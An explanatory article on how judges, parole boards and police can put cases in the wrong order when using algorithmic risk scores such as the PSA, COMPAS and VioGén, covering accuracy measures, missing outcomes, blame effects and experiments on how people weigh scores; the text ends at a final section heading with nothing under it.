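# How human reviewers misorder cases when they use algorithmic risk scores in policing and courts

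## Risk scores, priority labels and wrong priorities

Police forces, courts and parole authorities use risk scores to help them choose which people to detain, protect or supervise closely. A risk score is a number that estimates, from recorded facts about a case, how likely a specific bad outcome is, such as a missed court date or another assault on the same victim. Agencies usually turn the score into a priority label, such as "high risk" or "release without conditions". An official then reviews the case and decides what happens. The reviewer may depart from the label, which is called an override. Jail beds, protection officers and supervision hours are limited, so giving one case higher priority leaves less for others.

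A reviewer may put the wrong cases first even when the score orders them reasonably on average. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates the questions of how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens once a judge sees its output. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a tool can predict better than judges but change nothing in court because they ignore it.

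The reviewer depends on the stage. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home, and on what conditions. At sentencing, a judge chooses between prison and a community sentence. A parole board decides on early release, and parole officers then decide how closely to supervise the people released. In police triage, an officer who has taken a report of domestic abuse decides how much protection the victim gets.

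Three tools come up repeatedly. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants before trial in many American courts. COMPAS is a commercial American tool that courts and parole agencies use at several stages, including sentencing. In VioGén, the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for violence by partners and former partners, police answer a questionnaire and a formula calculates the victim's risk level. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which about two thirds of the responding US counties used a risk assessment tool before trial.

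### One case, from record to decision

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date from last year, and he has never served a sentence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts using the PSA, says that in most places that use the tool, staff look up such facts in databases and software adds up the points. Its *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes the point values, so anyone can check the result by hand.

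| Recorded fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Present charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction, none for felony or violence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years, none older | 2 | 1 | – |
| No past sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
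| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Final score (1 to 6)** | 4 | 5 | 2 (no violence flag) |

The PSA produces only these scores and does not recommend release or detention, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research explains in *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Each local system writes a matrix that turns the scores into suggested release conditions. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the matrix suggests release at monitoring level 4, the strictest level, for someone who scores 4 for missed court dates and 5 for new arrests (Severson and Ferguson, 2024, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*). The label is local policy, so a county can change it without changing the score. Until April 2023, Bernalillo County's matrix labeled the very highest scores "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". The county then changed that label to level 4 as well, because the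 tool's purpose was to set conditions for people whom a judge had already decided to release.

The judge can then follow the label or ask for less or more than it indicates. She may know things that the score leaves out, such as what the police report says, how strong the evidence is, whether the defendant has a job and a home, and perhaps what the victim says. Facts that are available to the reviewer but not to the algorithm are called private information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), a fixed function of the recorded facts X. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts missing from the record (their examples are expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo) and ε for noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. An override can improve on the score if it is based on U, but only by luck if it is based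 on ε.

Like most such tools, the PSA is simple enough to calculate on a sheet of paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods, which weight a handful of facts and add them up. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The owner of COMPAS publishes little about how it works, but researchers who have tried to reconstruct it find something close to a weighted sum. The only machine-learning tool that their review could identify in real use is a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees, at Pennsylvania's parole board. In simulations, machine learning only sometimes beats the older methods. Inputs as few and simple as age and criminal record may not contain many complicated patterns for it to find.

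### AUC and calibration

Researchers mostly judge a risk score by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures only how well the score ranks people. It is the chance that a random person who had the bad outcome scored higher than a random person who did not. Suppose five people leave custody with scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and police later arrest the ones who scored 5 and 2. Pairing each person who was arrested with each person who was not gives six pairs. The person who scored 5 ranks above all three people who were not arrested, while the person who scored 2 ranks above only the one who scored 1. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

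Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 people a 10 per cent risk, about ten of them should go on to have the outcome. A tool can be well calibrated without ranking people well. About 19 per cent of released defendants in the Bernalillo County study had a new charge before their case ended. A tool that gave every one of them a 19 per cent risk would be well calibrated overall, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it would not rank anyone above anyone else. Conversely, a tool that doubled everyone's true risk would rank people as well as possible but overstate the risk for all of them. A reviewer who wants to weigh the score against private information needs it to be calibrated, because she has to know how much risk the number represents before she can adjust it.

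### How accurate the tools are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, citing Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues' review of 11 studies. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reports a wider range, 0.57 to 0.75, across independent studies with more than 500 people each. Police tools perform about as well. *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (Burghart) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 29 studies and 256,125 people, which found a pooled AUC of 0.67 overall and 0.64 for tools that predict violence between partners.

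Researchers describe these similar numbers differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the validity of pretrial tools "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing tools poor to moderate. The difference is probably due partly to the benchmarks used. Severson and Ferguson apply a set to the PSA that counts 0.64 to 0.71 as good and anything higher as excellent. Fazel and colleagues refuse to use such cut-offs because they vary between studies and should depend on the tool's purpose.

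The published figures may also overstate how well the tools predict. Burghart reports that studies by a tool's own developers find notably higher AUCs than independent studies do. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of their 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. Only two of the 36 studies in their full set reported any measure of calibration. Both measures were for Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, and in one of the studies it predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. The outcomes studied are also limited to arrests, charges or convictions, which exclude unrecorded crimes.

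In the 22,387 Bernalillo County cases, the PSA's AUC was 0.67 for missed court dates and 0.64 for new criminal activity. About 8 per cent of people with the lowest new-arrest score had a new charge before their case ended, compared with about 30 per cent of people with the highest. (These rates cover only defendants who spent time in the community; what the others would have done is unknown.) Of the 862 people in the study with the same pair of scores as the 21-year-old, 232 had a new charge, or 27 per cent. The score correctly ranks people like him as riskier than the average defendant, but a judge who read level 4 as a forecast that such a person would offend again would be wrong nearly three times in four.

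Group rates are an even poorer guide to individuals when the outcome is violence. Among people with the PSA's violence flag, 8.7 per cent had a new violent charge, against 4.0 per cent of those without it, so more than nine in ten flagged people had no such charge. Because about five times as many people had no flag, they accounted for around seven in ten of those with a new violent charge. The flag predicts new violent charges less well (AUC 0.57) than the six-point scale behind it (0.62), and Severson and Ferguson point out that reducing a scale to yes or no loses information. A reviewer who sees only the flag cannot rank cases as finely as the scale allows.

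Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, reply to critics that these tools should be compared with an unaided judge, who often has a few minutes per case, rather than with perfection. That comparison seems fair for deciding whether a court should use a tool at all, but it is less help to a judge who already has one and must decide how far to trust it about a particular defendant.

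### What makes a priority wrong

A wrong priority is a case that the reviewer places ahead of another with a greater risk of the outcome the decision is meant to prevent. For example, a judge might have one place left at the strictest level of supervision and have to choose between the 21-year-old and a 40-year-old man who has no record of any kind and is charged with assault. The older man scores 1 for missed court dates and 1 for new arrests. Of the 2,661 people in Bernalillo County with that pair of scores, 8 per cent had a new charge, compared with 27 per cent of people with the younger man's scores. The judge gives the place to the older man because assault sounds worse than car theft. If the aim is to prevent new arrests, and she knows nothing else about either man that changes which of them is the greater risk, the older man is a wrong priority.

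The same choice may be defensible if the aim is to prevent violence. Both men have two points on the PSA's violence scale, the younger man for his pending charge and his conviction, and the older man for the assault charge itself. A priority is therefore wrong only relative to a stated outcome. A fair comparison of two orderings must also use the same capacity, meaning the number of available places.

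False positives and false negatives are different errors from wrong priorities. A false positive is a person labelled high risk who does not go on to have the outcome, and a false negative is a person labelled low risk who does. Both are identified afterwards by comparing what happened to one person with a label based on a cut-off. A wrong priority concerns the order of two people, judged by their risks beforehand. If the judge had given the place to the 21-year-old and he had stayed out of trouble, he would count as a false positive, but putting him first would still have been right. Lowering the cut-off for "high risk" produces more false positives and fewer false negatives but does not change the order of the cases.

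For the same reason, an AUC does not directly measure wrong priorities. Suppose half of all defendants have a true risk of 30 per cent, the other half have a true risk of 8 per cent, and a tool identifies each person's risk correctly. It never ranks a safer person above a riskier one, but its AUC is only 0.68 because chance still determines which of them go on to offend. It is hard to know how much of the gap between real tools' AUCs and a perfect 1 comes from this kind of chance and how much comes from bad ordering.

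Some writers describe the problem as a "false priority", but the phrase seems to have no settled technical definition. Researchers usually write about overrides and prediction mistakes, which are narrower ideas. An override may be correct, and a reviewer can put cases in the wrong order without overriding anything.

That last possibility is one of two ways a wrong priority can reach the final decision. In the assault example, the score ordered the cases correctly by risk of new arrest, and the judge introduced the error. The score can also order cases wrongly and the reviewer can follow it. The PSA adds two points to the new-arrest total of anyone aged 22 or younger, yet Severson and Ferguson found practically no correlation between age group and new criminal activity in Bernalillo County (−0.016). The 21-year-old has seven points, which puts him at level 4, while a 30-year-old man with the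 same record plus a felony conviction has six points and is at level 3. Without the two points for age, the 21-year-old would have five points and also be at level 3. If being young doesn't predict new criminal activity in that county, the tool ranks the two men in the wrong order, and a judge who follows both labels repeats the mistake. A simple correlation could hide a real effect of age, because young people have had less time to build up a record. But a random forest that took the other factors into account also ranked age among the least useful of them.

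The first route calls for fewer overrides and the second for more, so a count of overrides cannot by itself show whether reviewers are doing well. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving other evidence its due weight, leads to the second. Anchoring, the pull of an early number on later estimates, can lead to either. A judge who sees the score of 5 first may adjust too little for what the file contains, and one who first hears a prosecutor's bail request may adjust too little for the score.

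## How to tell a wrong priority from a different aim

A reviewer can override a priority label without ranking the cases badly. She may agree with the score's order but want to detain more people than the label recommends, or she may have a lawful aim that the score leaves out, such as making the punishment fit the crime. Her priority is wrong only if she has misjudged who is riskier.

### Recorded facts, private information and noise

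As before, X stands for the recorded facts, U for the reviewer's private information and ε for noise. Y is the outcome the decision should prevent, such as a missed court date. A fact belongs in U if it helps to predict Y among people with the same record, and in ε if it doesn't, even if it seems telling in the courtroom.

It is often unclear whether a judge is responding to noise or to useful information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count a defendant's demeanour as noise, but *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) uses it as an example of useful private information, because defendants who seem responsible may be more likely both to be released and to return to court. Either view could be right, and only data on outcomes can settle the question. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that a key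 problem appears to be that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) models how bail judges go from predicting risk to deciding whom to release. In the model, each judge estimates every defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and releases everyone below her own threshold. Two judges can therefore rank defendants identically but release different numbers of them, or release the same number but rank them differently.

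A judge can rank cases differently from the score because she has private information or because she weighs the recorded facts differently. Neither is necessarily a mistake. Many pretrial tools are deliberately simple, so a judge who gives more weight to being on parole than the tool does could be right. Private information can also be useless. Angelova and colleagues give the example of whether the local football team won that week.

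### Comparing orderings at the same capacity

A judge's risk threshold for jailing someone depends on how bad she thinks each kind of error is. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) write c_I for how bad it is to jail someone who would not have offended or missed court, and c_II for how bad it is to release someone who does. The judge minimises expected harm by jailing anyone whose risk is above c_I / (c_I + c_II). If she thinks the second error is four times as bad as the first, her threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If she thinks it is nine times as bad, her threshold is 10 per cent and she jails more people. We cannot tell from data on reoffending which weighting is correct.

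Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 per cent of defendants, they ask what the misconduct rate would have been if the 80 per cent with the lowest scores had gone free instead. A judge who is merely stricter than the label, and otherwise agrees with the score's order, gets the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. If her rate is higher, her ranking is worse than the score's, and if it is lower, her ranking is better. (By this measure, about nine in ten of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm.)

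A small example shows why capacity has to be the same on both sides of a comparison. Suppose a police unit has five reports of domestic abuse and can protect three of the victims. The victims' risks of another assault, correctly estimated from the record, are 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The expected number of harms reached is the sum of the protected victims' risks, which is the number of assaults they would suffer on average without protection.

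| Who gets the three places | Expected harms reached |
| --- | --- |
| The three highest scores: 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 1.5 |
| The 0.20 case replaces the 0.50 case | 1.2 |
| Same swap, but private information truly raises the 0.20 case to 0.70 | 1.7 |
| The case raised to 0.70 replaces the 0.40 case instead | 1.8 |

Now suppose that an officer finds a fourth place and protects the victims at 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. She reaches 1.7 expected harms, more than the score's 1.5 with three places, but only because she protects one more person. The four highest scores would have reached 1.8, so her ordering is worse by 0.1. If she had given the fourth place to the victim at 0.30, she would have been more protective than the label while still following the score's order.

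Police can often protect only a limited number of people. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points out that bail judges, unlike an agency with a fixed supply of housing for homeless people, decide how many people get money bail. Holding a bail judge's release rate fixed is therefore a way to isolate how she ranks people, and it doesn't show whether she releases the right number. It also gives only an average for each judge, so ten good overrides and ten equally bad ones would cancel out.

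### When a swap helps

Swapping two cases doesn't affect the rest of the list, so the expected number of harms reached changes by the risk of the case moved up minus the risk of the case moved down. In the table, moving the 0.20 case above the 0.50 case lowers that number by 0.30. If the actual risk of the 0.20 case is 0.70, the same swap raises it by 0.20. A swap helps only if the case moved up is riskier, on all the evidence, than the case moved down.

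Even when excellent private information shows that a case is riskier than its score, the officer's choice of which case to move down matters. Suppose the officer learns something that raises the 0.20 case to 0.45. Replacing the 0.40 case with it would gain 0.05, but replacing the 0.50 case would lose 0.05. The swap that reaches 1.7 does better than following the score, but it leaves the 0.40 case ahead of the 0.50 case, which is a wrong priority. Moving down the 0.40 case instead would have reached 1.8.

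Private information can also justify a swap by showing that the case moved down is less risky than its score suggests. If the officer knows that the suspect in the 0.50 case has just gone to prison for something else, the officer can probably put the 0.20 case ahead of it without knowing anything new about the 0.20 case.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong private information has to be. A risk of 0.20 means odds of 1 to 4, and a risk of 0.50 means even odds. Among cases with the same record, a fact must be four times as common in those that end in another assault as in those that don't to raise the case's risk from 0.20 to 0.50. To raise it to 0.70, the fact must be about nine times as common. A credible threat to kill may be that informative, but a general impression of the suspect probably isn't.

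The condition about having the same record matters because a reviewer can easily count the same evidence twice. If the victim describes an earlier assault that police have recorded, the score may already include it. Her account may still add something, for example about how severe the assault was, but much less than if the police had never heard of it.

### How bands hide the order

Suppose an agency labels every risk from 0.30 to 0.59 "medium". A reviewer who sees only the label can't tell a case at 0.31 from a case at 0.59. If she has one place to give, she will choose the lower-risk case half the time, and each time she does, she will prevent 0.28 fewer expected harms.

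With the same bands, one of the five abuse cases is high, three are medium and one is low. The officer protects the high case and then has to choose two of the three medium ones. Any two would comply with the labels. If she chooses at random, the cases she protects account for 1.4 expected harms on average, or 1.3 if she is unlucky. If she could see the scores, they would account for 1.5.

Kentucky used bands like this for bail between 2011 and 2013. Its tool gave each defendant a number of points, and Albright reports that 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Court staff told the judge the level over the phone but not the points. The judge therefore heard "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points and for one with 13, but "high" for one with 14.

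A risk level also doesn't give the judge a probability. If she hears "moderate", she knows that the defendant is riskier than someone rated low, but not whether his risk is 15 or 40 per cent, so she has no number to adjust. Grouping scores into levels does less harm if the score is so imprecise that differences within a level mean little, or if the reviewer can also see the number.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

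Unlike in the example, researchers working with real data don't know everyone's risk. They have to estimate it from outcomes, and the reviewer's decisions affect which outcomes they can see. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. This is the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is supposed to improve.

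Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 60 of them, six of whom miss a court date, and detains the other 40. If she chose whom to detain using accurate information that isn't in the data, 30 per cent of those 40 might have missed court had they been released. Releasing all 100 would then have led to 18 missed court dates. An analyst who assumed that the detained defendants would miss court at the same 10 per cent rate as those released, because their scores are the same, would predict only 10.

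The analyst assumes that the judge's private information is worthless, then finds that she detained 40 people no riskier than the ones she released. That assumption settles in advance the question the study was meant to answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers when judges may have information the algorithm lacks. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded facts account for any link between who goes free and who would offend.

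Missing outcomes also affect the tools. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that past bail decisions censor the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. A randomised trial does not automatically remove the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, but the trial data cannot show what defendants who got cash bail would have done if the judge had released them without it.

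### How random assignment of judges helps

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Over enough cases, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release a larger share than others. The lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict judges would have detained, so researchers can observe what happens after those defendants are released.

A method called contraction uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. A researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, sets aside the ten with the highest risk scores, and compares the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the lenient judge's 80 offended, using the score to choose the extra ten detentions worked better than the strict judge's own choices. *Learning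 with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and says that researchers have used it to show that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

Contraction cannot show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does. Angelova and colleagues extend the comparison by extrapolating from how the misconduct rate changes between strict and lenient judges, among all defendants at or below a given score. Suppose that judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of this group see misconduct rates of 10, 11 and 12 per cent among those they release. Extending the line to 100 per cent gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13 per cent if everyone in the group were released. The researchers repeat this for many score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

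The line is least reliable in its last stretch, where there may be no data. A few defendants whom every judge detains might be much riskier than the trend suggests. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they used straight lines, when they used more flexible ones, and when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest. Their method also allows for differences in how well judges predict misconduct, which they set out to measure.

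### Aims missing from the record

Random assignment does not reveal what a judge was trying to achieve. Researchers call it the omitted payoff problem when a decision serves a purpose that the data leave out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of sentencing, where judges usually consider retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. A judge might send a low-risk man to prison because his crime was serious. A study that measured only reoffending would count that as a bad prediction, even if she had predicted his risk perfectly.

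Bail is easier to study because the law often allows fewer aims. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so they may not detain a defendant for refusing to admit guilt. Even there, a judge might care more about new crimes than about missed court dates. In the swap example, suppose 0.50 is one defendant's risk of missing a court date and 0.20 is the other's risk of committing a serious assault. Moving up the 0.20 case is right if the assault would be more than two and a half times as bad as the missed date, because 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.50. In a study that counted both outcomes equally, this would look like a wrong priority.

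Researchers can test whether judges were pursuing a different aim by repeating the analysis with different outcomes. Angelova and colleagues did this with only missed court dates, only new crimes and only new violent crimes, and then with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar each time. They were also similar across groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, which makes it less likely that judges did badly because they were favouring some groups.

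These checks cannot rule out every hidden aim. But if the law permits only one aim, a judge who pursues another is doing her job worse, however well she can predict misconduct. At sentencing the law permits more than one aim, so a researcher who wants to call a priority wrong must first say how much weight the judge should have given to risk.

### When protection prevents the harm

Detention hides what a defendant would have done if released, whereas police protection changes an outcome that can still be observed. Suppose officers protect a victim whose risk of another assault is 0.60, which halves the risk to 0.30, and leave another victim, whose risk is 0.40, without protection. Over many such pairs, the unprotected victims will suffer more assaults, so the officers will appear to have put the wrong cases first even though they got the order right. Recalculating the score from those data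 could lower it for the cases in which protection works best.

Protection may also work better for some victims than for others. Perhaps the suspect in the 0.60 case ignores court orders, so protection lowers the victim's risk by only 0.06, while in the 0.40 case it lowers the risk by 0.20. An officer who wants to prevent as many assaults as possible should protect the second victim, while one instructed to protect whoever is in most danger should protect the first. Both officers may have estimated the risks correctly and still order the cases differently because their aims differ.

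*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) defines the best decision by the difference between the outcome with the intervention and the outcome without it. Ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by this difference only in special cases. Detention comes close to being such a case because it prevents nearly all missed court dates and new crimes outside jail, so it prevents the most among the riskiest people. Protection orders and supervision probably don't come close. To measure their effect, a police force would need to know what happens in similar cases without protection, and it could hardly withhold protection from people in serious danger to find out.

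### Does a label inform the reviewer or change who gets the blame?

A score or a label such as "high risk" can change a judge's decision by raising her estimate of the defendant's risk, which is the only effect considered so far. A label may also change what happens to the judge if she makes a mistake. If she releases someone labelled "detain" and he commits a crime, people can ask why she ignored the warning. If the label said "release", she can point to it in her defence.

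In their 2022 paper, McLaughlin and Spiess model this blame as an extra penalty that applies only if the judge goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Without the penalty, the judge who thinks a bad release is four times as bad as a needless detention jails anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent. Suppose a needless detention counts as 1, a bad release counts as 4, and the blame for releasing someone against a "detain" label adds another 5. Her threshold for people with that label then falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 per cent.

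Now she sees two defendants. After considering the label and everything else she knows, she thinks the first has a 15 per cent risk and the second 18 per cent. The first has a "detain" label and the second doesn't. She jails the first and releases the second. She estimated both risks correctly and knows she has jailed the safer man, so more training in predicting risk would not help her.

In this model, stronger blame makes the judge follow the label more often. Her decisions get worse on average because she acts less on her private information. The effect is largest when she is unsure. If she knew for certain what a defendant would do, she would ignore the label because she would have no mistake to fear. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation, which could not happen if a judge treated it purely as information and interpreted it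 correctly.

Judges are unlikely to be blamed equally for both kinds of mistaken override. If a judge detains a harmless defendant despite a "release" label, nobody finds out that he would have committed no crime. But the mistake may be on the news if she releases a dangerous defendant despite a "detain" label. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after someone given low bail went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

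To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to study judges who already know the risk level and then start to receive a recommendation based on it. If labels only provide information, the judges' decisions should stay the same, because they learn nothing new. If labels also shift blame, a recommendation to be lenient should make judges more lenient, because they can expect less blame if something goes wrong. Kentucky made nearly this change in 2011, and Albright's results fit the blame explanation.

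But pressure to follow the label is not always bad. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge interprets her evidence correctly and agrees with the tool's designer about how bad each error is. They note that if she disagrees with the designer, the pressure may improve decisions by the designer's standards. The same is probably true of a judge who mistakes noise for private information, because most of the overrides she avoids for fear of blame would have been bad.

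## Experiments on how people weigh a risk score

When a judge departs from a risk score, she may have private information, another lawful aim or a fear of blame, and nobody learns what the people she detains would have done. Experiments can remove most of these complications. Researchers write short descriptions, called vignettes, of real people whom courts released and whose later records the researchers have. They show a score to some participants but not to others, and ask everyone how likely each person was to offend. Because participants learn almost nothing that the algorithm lacks, those who depart from the score are nearly always weighing the recorded facts differently or responding to noise.

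Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of 25 defendants, out of a pool of 500, and estimated the chance that each one would miss court or commit a crime before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a score from a model the researchers had built. The model's AUC was 0.67, similar to that of the tools in use. Participants earned a reward for each prediction equal to 1 minus the squared error. For a defendant who came to court and committed no crime before trial, a prediction of 0 per cent earned 1, a prediction of 50 per cent earned 0.75 and a prediction of 100 per cent earned nothing.

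| Who made the predictions | Average reward | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The gap in reward between people and the algorithm was about three fifths smaller for participants who saw the score than for those who did not. Over their 25 cases, 24 per cent of the participants who saw the score did better than the algorithm and 64 per cent did worse.

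The reward does not measure how well people order cases, because they can raise it a good deal by getting the general level of risk right without ordering any two defendants better. In the data from which the 500 defendants came, about 30 per cent of those released missed court or had a new arrest. If the 500 were typical, a participant who ignored every vignette and answered 30 per cent each time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score.

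### How far people follow a score

Green and Chen measured how much weight people gave the score by comparing the average predictions of those who saw it and those who didn't, for the same defendant. Suppose people without the score put his risk at 50 per cent on average, the score is 30 per cent, and people who see it average 38 per cent. The average has shifted by 12 of a possible 20 points, which is a weight of 0.6. The average weight was 0.61, so participants relied on the score more than on their own judgement, but they still departed from it in 59 per cent of their predictions.

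Among participants who described their method, the ten who said they had copied the score earned 0.81 on average, those who had combined it with their own view earned 0.79, and the nine who had ignored it earned 0.77. The first and last groups are very small, but the pattern is what one would expect if participants' own views added nothing useful to the score.

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found a much smaller effect. Participants predicted whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction, learned that the program was right for 68 per cent of defendants, and answered again. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their answer in only 7 per cent of cases.

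The advice pushed answers towards predicting no new crime, which was the less reliable of the program's two predictions. The program predicted that 18 of the 50 defendants would reoffend, but 24 did. It missed nine reoffenders and raised three false alarms, so it was right about 15 of the 18 people it predicted would reoffend, but only 23 of the 32 it predicted would not.

The form of the question probably explains part of why a score carried 61 per cent of the weight in one experiment and changed 7 per cent of the answers in another. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 people to predict whether offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested. Each person judged 40 offenders and gave both a percentage and a yes-or-no answer. Among participants who answered before seeing the score and could then revise,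 the average distance between their percentage and the score fell from 18.8 points to 13.3. But they changed their yes-or-no answer only 10 per cent of the time, and sometimes away from the score, so their agreement with the yes or no that the score implied rose only from 62 to 65 per cent.

So a score can noticeably shift people's beliefs about risk without changing most of their verdicts. Because officials often choose between only two or three options, the smaller figures are a better guide to how many decisions a score would change.

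Participants' predictions of rearrest did not follow consistently from their own risk estimates either. They could earn the most by predicting rearrest whenever they thought it more likely than not. Yet they predicted it for about a quarter of the offenders whose risk they had put below 50 per cent, and most participants had no fixed cut-off. Without one, a participant will sometimes predict rearrest for one offender but not for another they rate as riskier. If these predictions had decided who was detained, some detentions would have put a lower-risk offender ahead of a higher-risk one by the participant's own estimates, and a more accurate score would not necessarily have prevented this.

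Participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy and the algorithm's. In Green and Chen's experiment, more confident participants did slightly worse. Participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the 25 defendants each of them saw, even though that accuracy varied widely between participants. Fogliato and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own accuracy corresponded to their actual accuracy only while they were learning the outcomes of the cases.

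### What immediate feedback teaches

Immediate feedback helps explain a well-known claim that untrained people predict as well as an algorithm. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. Their 400 online participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. But the participants learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right, while a bail judge may wait months to find out how a released defendant behaved, if she finds out at all.

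Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 participants. On the original question, where 48 per cent of defendants had a new arrest, the results were nearly the same. Participants were right 64 per cent of the time with feedback and 62 per cent without. The researchers then asked about arrests for violent crime, which only 11 per cent of defendants had. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. Participants with feedback were right 83 per cent of the time by the end, but those without it were right only 60 per cent of the time, even though the instructions repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were.

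Predicting that no defendant would be arrested for a violent crime would also have been right 89 per cent of the time. Feedback may therefore have taught participants mainly to say "no" more often, which takes no skill at telling one defendant from another. Feedback also doesn't seem to teach people to use a score. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants the true outcome after every case, the participants were no more likely to follow the program's advice, even if most of the early advice had been correct.

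Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and algorithms ranked offenders by risk, which is closer to the question of wrong priorities. They considered an agency with limited resources that wants to supervise the people most likely to reoffend. In one set of 1,954 offenders, 9 per cent, or about 175 people, returned to prison. The half that participants without feedback rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who returned, compared with 50 per cent for a random draw. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R, a checklist that many prison and probation services use, included 74 per cent, and the riskiest half according to a statistical model that the researchers fitted included 80 per cent. With the same number of places, an agency using the LSI-R would have supervised about 28 more of the people who returned to prison than one using the participants' ratings.

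The gap between the participants and the LSI-R was smaller in a group where reoffending was more common. The half of that group that participants rated riskiest contained 57 per cent of the reoffenders, compared with 62 per cent for the half that the LSI-R rated riskiest.

In both comparisons, the participants had read long descriptions, which added ten facts about matters such as work, education and drug use to the basic five. When they read only the basic five, they ordered cases about as well as the tools. The extra facts helped the statistical model order cases better, but helped the participants little or not at all. A fuller file is useful only to someone who can work out how much each fact matters, and these participants mostly couldn't. This limits a common argument for human review, that the reviewer has a fuller file than the algorithm.

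*Scientific American* reported that researchers who had worked on the earlier study contested these results. None of Lin's participants saw a risk score, so the dispute is about how well people predict without one. This matters for how people use scores, because a reviewer who orders cases little better than chance on her own has little to contribute when she adjusts a score.

### Seeing a score changes how much risk counts

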